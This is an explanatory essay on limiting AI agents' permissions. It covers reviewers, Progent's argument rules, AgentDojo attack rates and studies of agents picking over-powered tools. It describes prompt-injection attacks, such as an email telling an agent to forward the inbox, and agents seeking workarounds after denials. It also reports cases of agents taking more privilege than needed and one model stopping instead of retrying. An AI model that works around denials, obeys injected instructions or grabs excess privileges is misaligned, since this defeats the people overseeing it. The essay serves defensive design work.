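Codex's reviewer checks only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720. On artificial test cases, Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections of the main kinds. They caution that it gives no guarantee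 and does not monitor what happens inside the sandbox.

An agent that is denied an action may look for a similar one that will be approved, as Dantzig's program did when it replaced bran with molasses. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that Codex therefore tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, and ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. If a reviewer missed each dangerous variant with an independent probability of 17%, an agent would get at least one through 43% of the time with three tries and 98% of the time with 20.

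### Rules on the arguments of each call

Researchers have tried to make permissions more precise without asking a person or a model to judge each action. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more.

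In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says:

1. The starting policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The rule-writing model proposes permission to read email, look up the account and post to Slack. This expands the policy, so it needs approval.
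3. The agent finds that the account's name is "alice". The model limits posting to that account, and this narrower policy takes effect at once.
4. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the rule-writing model, it may propose permission to send email, but that is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.
5. The agent posts the summary.

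To tell an expansion from a narrowing, Progent uses a solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that every call allowed under the new policy was already allowed under the old one. The solver considers all possible arguments, so the answer doesn't depend on which cases somebody thought to test. Only 6% of updates in the main benchmark were expansions.

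That benchmark, AgentDojo, simulates office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o as the agent, the attacks succeeded as follows:

| Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Rules written once, from the user's request | 2.5% |
| Rules updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Rules updated, with a person reviewing them | 0% |

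The agent completed about as many of its ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o is an old model, and attacks succeed less often against newer ones even without protection. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Shi and colleagues also tested a filter that selects which tools an agent may use but doesn't check their arguments, much like a plain allowlist. It let more attacks through than Progent did, and agents completed fewer tasks with it, because it could only permit a tool entirely or remove it.

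Progent blocks tool calls that the task doesn't need, however unusual their arguments, but the agent still chooses among the calls that the rules allow. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't help when an attacker tricks an agent into preferring one valid product over another. A badly written policy leaves the agent more calls to choose from. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on the policy being correct and complete.

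### Policies for each task and labels on data

Conseca, another research system, also has a language model write a policy for each task. Shi and colleagues note that, unlike Progent, it has no deterministic check on what the model writes. The row for rules written once gives a rough idea of how much protection per-task policies can provide, although the data come from Progent, not Conseca.

A policy of this kind removes actions unrelated to the request. An agent told to summarize an inbox gets no permission to send mail, even if its owner has approved the email tool for other work. The policy still allows strange ways of doing the requested task, and a vague request produces a loose policy. If someone asks for cheap printer paper, the policy has to permit buying paper, which includes ordering three years' supply.

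Two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, control where information may go. CaMeL works out the steps of a task from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can affect them. An email can then supply a value, such as the date of a meeting, but it can't add a step. According to Shi and colleagues, developers have to rebuild the agent to use CaMeL, and it affects how well the agent completes tasks.

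FIDES labels data by how confidential it is and how far to trust its source. The labels follow the data through each operation, and the system checks them before it lets a tool use the data. Somebody has to label the sources in advance.

Labels would solve the problem of the office assistant that may read private files and send messages, because they can block only the messages that carry private data to the wrong person. But they don't prevent bad choices that leak no private data. For example, an agent comparing offers has good reason to use a vendor's low price, even though that price is untrusted data.

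### Choosing more power than the task needs

Even with such protections, an agent may have several permitted ways to do a job. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and it requested a role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic reviewer blocked the request.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use a more powerful tool than a task requires. They wrote 544 tasks, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, any of which could do the job. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by rewriting the company's database directly. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, while the powerful tools always worked.

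Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 tasks, or 9.7%. It chose the powerful tool immediately in only five of these tasks; in 13 it did so after one failure, and in 35 after two. An agent trying to complete a task has a reason to use a stronger tool when the ordinary one fails, even if waiting a moment would have been enough.

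Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. For one small Qwen model, such training cut the score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training the model specifically to avoid such use worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on the same tasks in October. They added a note to each tool's description that rated its power from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

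| Added information | Powerful tool before trying every ordinary one | Powerful tool at any point | Task finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Ratings | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The ratings alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The model tried each ordinary tool once, got three temporary errors and then used a powerful tool anyway. With both additions, it more often retried the ordinary call, which succeeded the second time. Irrelevant notes about response times did not reduce the problem in any of the eight models, so the content of the ratings mattered.

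Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used the powerful tools, but it finished only 19.9% of the tasks without extra help. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%. A designer who measured only overuse of the powerful tools would have missed how few tasks it finished.

Parkinson and colleagues write that enforcement "bounds the set of actions an agent may take", but the agent can still choose badly within that set. Their ratings and instruction make a strange choice less likely but don't rule it out.

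### What a plain list does well

A plain allowlist of the ordinary tools would have beaten every method tested on these 544 tasks. Those tools were enough for every task, and the agent could not have used the powerful ones. In real work, the ordinary tools may not always be enough. An office that needs a powerful tool twice a year can still keep it off the everyday list and add it when needed.

An allowlist also works regardless of why an agent misbehaves. Anthropic argues that training, instructions and automatic reviewers change what an agent tends to do, whereas limits on its environment change what it can do. If a password never enters the sandbox, the agent can't leak it, even if an attacker tricks the agent, a user is careless or the model devises its own workaround.

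Suppose an agent could lose $1 million in one action and a reviewer misses 7% of such actions. The average loss per attempt is then $70,000. Capping the loss at $20,000 does better even without a reviewer, and adding the reviewer reduces the average to $1,400. An agent that searches for the best option is also less worrying when the worst outcome is tolerable.

But the limit has to apply to the harm itself, and a short allowlist entry can permit more than its author thinks. Anthropic used to treat its list of approved websites as a filter on destinations. After the Claude Cowork case, in which files could leave through Anthropic's own service, the company concluded that each entry is better understood as a "capability grant" covering every function the site offers. To fix the problem, it added a rule about arguments that requires requests to that service to carry the session's own credentials.

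### A constructed example: the purchasing agent

The following example is invented. An office lets an AI agent "buy from 200 approved vendors, up to $5,000 an order", and tells it to keep costs down. The author of the rule pictures a few boxes of paper from the stationer and now and then a chair. The agent compares every offer from all 200 vendors and finds these:

| Permitted choice | Why it scores well | What the author would object to |
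|---|---|---|
| 20 desks for $19,000, in four orders of $4,750 | Bulk price per desk | Nobody approved a $19,000 purchase |
| 1,600 reams of paper at $3.10 each, for $4,960 | A normal order costs $4.50 a ream | The office uses 40 reams a month, so this will last more than three years |
| A laptop from a caterer for $610 | The usual supplier charges $700 | The office checked the caterer's food and not its electronics |
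| Software at $1 for the first month | The order comes to $1 | It renews at $400 a month, so the first year costs $4,401 |
| A chair with six-week delivery and no returns | It saves $30 | Somebody needs the chair now |

The paper order is almost exactly at the spending limit, and the score doesn't include storage, delivery time or the right to return goods. The laptop may be a bargain, but it is also the offer the office knows least about.

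The original rule is still much better than no rule. It blocks orders from vendors the office has never checked, and no single order can cost more than $5,000 up front. But it doesn't limit the number of orders. One $5,000 order from each allowed vendor would cost $1 million, and the agent could place them all in a day.

### Rewriting the rule

A better rule has three parts:

- **Limits on arguments.** Each vendor may sell only the kinds of goods it was approved for. An order may cover at most three months' normal use. The vendor must deliver to the office within ten working days and accept returns, and nothing may renew automatically.
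- **Running totals.** Orders for the same kind of goods within 30 days count as one order toward the $5,000 limit. All purchases together may not exceed $20,000 a month.
- **Review of rare choices.** A person checks any order whose vendor, quantity or price is rarer than 1 in 100 among past approved orders for the same kind of goods.

If the office buys 30 kinds of goods and each vendor is approved for two, the limit on goods alone cuts the possible pairings of vendor and goods from 6,000 to 400 and excludes the caterer's laptop. The other limits on arguments exclude the paper, the software and the chair, and the running total stops the second order of desks. With all these limits in place, the worst month costs $20,000.

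Progent's rules could express the limits on arguments, but they can't add up earlier orders because each condition refers only to the current call. The rule-writing model could lower the spending limit after every purchase, but it could miss an update. Keeping the totals in the payment system is safer, since it processes every order, even if several agents are buying at once.

The third part covers whatever the other two miss, such as a suspiciously low price from the right kind of vendor. It must compare each order only with others for the same kind of item, such as paper or chairs. If the office has 2,000 past orders spread evenly over 200 vendors, each vendor accounts for only 0.5% of them, so a cutoff of 1 in 100 across all orders would send every order to review.

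A search will also push toward the new limits, so the agent may order exactly three months' paper every time and choose delivery on the tenth day. Each limit should therefore be a value that the office would accept in every order. Someone should also review new orders before adding them to the record of past orders. Otherwise, if the agent keeps choosing the largest quantity that counts as ordinary, large orders will fill the record and the cutoff will gradually rise.

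The checks mostly add delay. Suppose the office places 100 orders a month, a reviewer takes four working hours to reply, and reading a request takes ten minutes. If the agent chose as the staff used to, each of the three checks would flag about one order in 100, so at most three orders a month would wait, for up to 12 hours in total, and the reviewer would spend up to half an hour reading. But a cost-minimizing agent looks for unusual offers. If it triggered 30 reviews, orders would wait 120 hours in total, and the reviewer would spend five hours reading and might start approving requests out of habit.

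The office can reduce the waiting and reading by having the agent place the best ordinary order at once unless an unusual one would save at least $50. If eight of the 30 unusual offers pass that test, the total wait falls to 32 hours and the reading to 80 minutes. Each request should show the ordinary order next to the unusual one, with the saving and the reason for the flag, so that the reviewer can compare them. At $60 an hour, reading a request costs $10, so the savings cover the reviewer's time if at least one in five requests is approved. The running totals also cause some delay, because a department that really needs 20 desks now has to ask.
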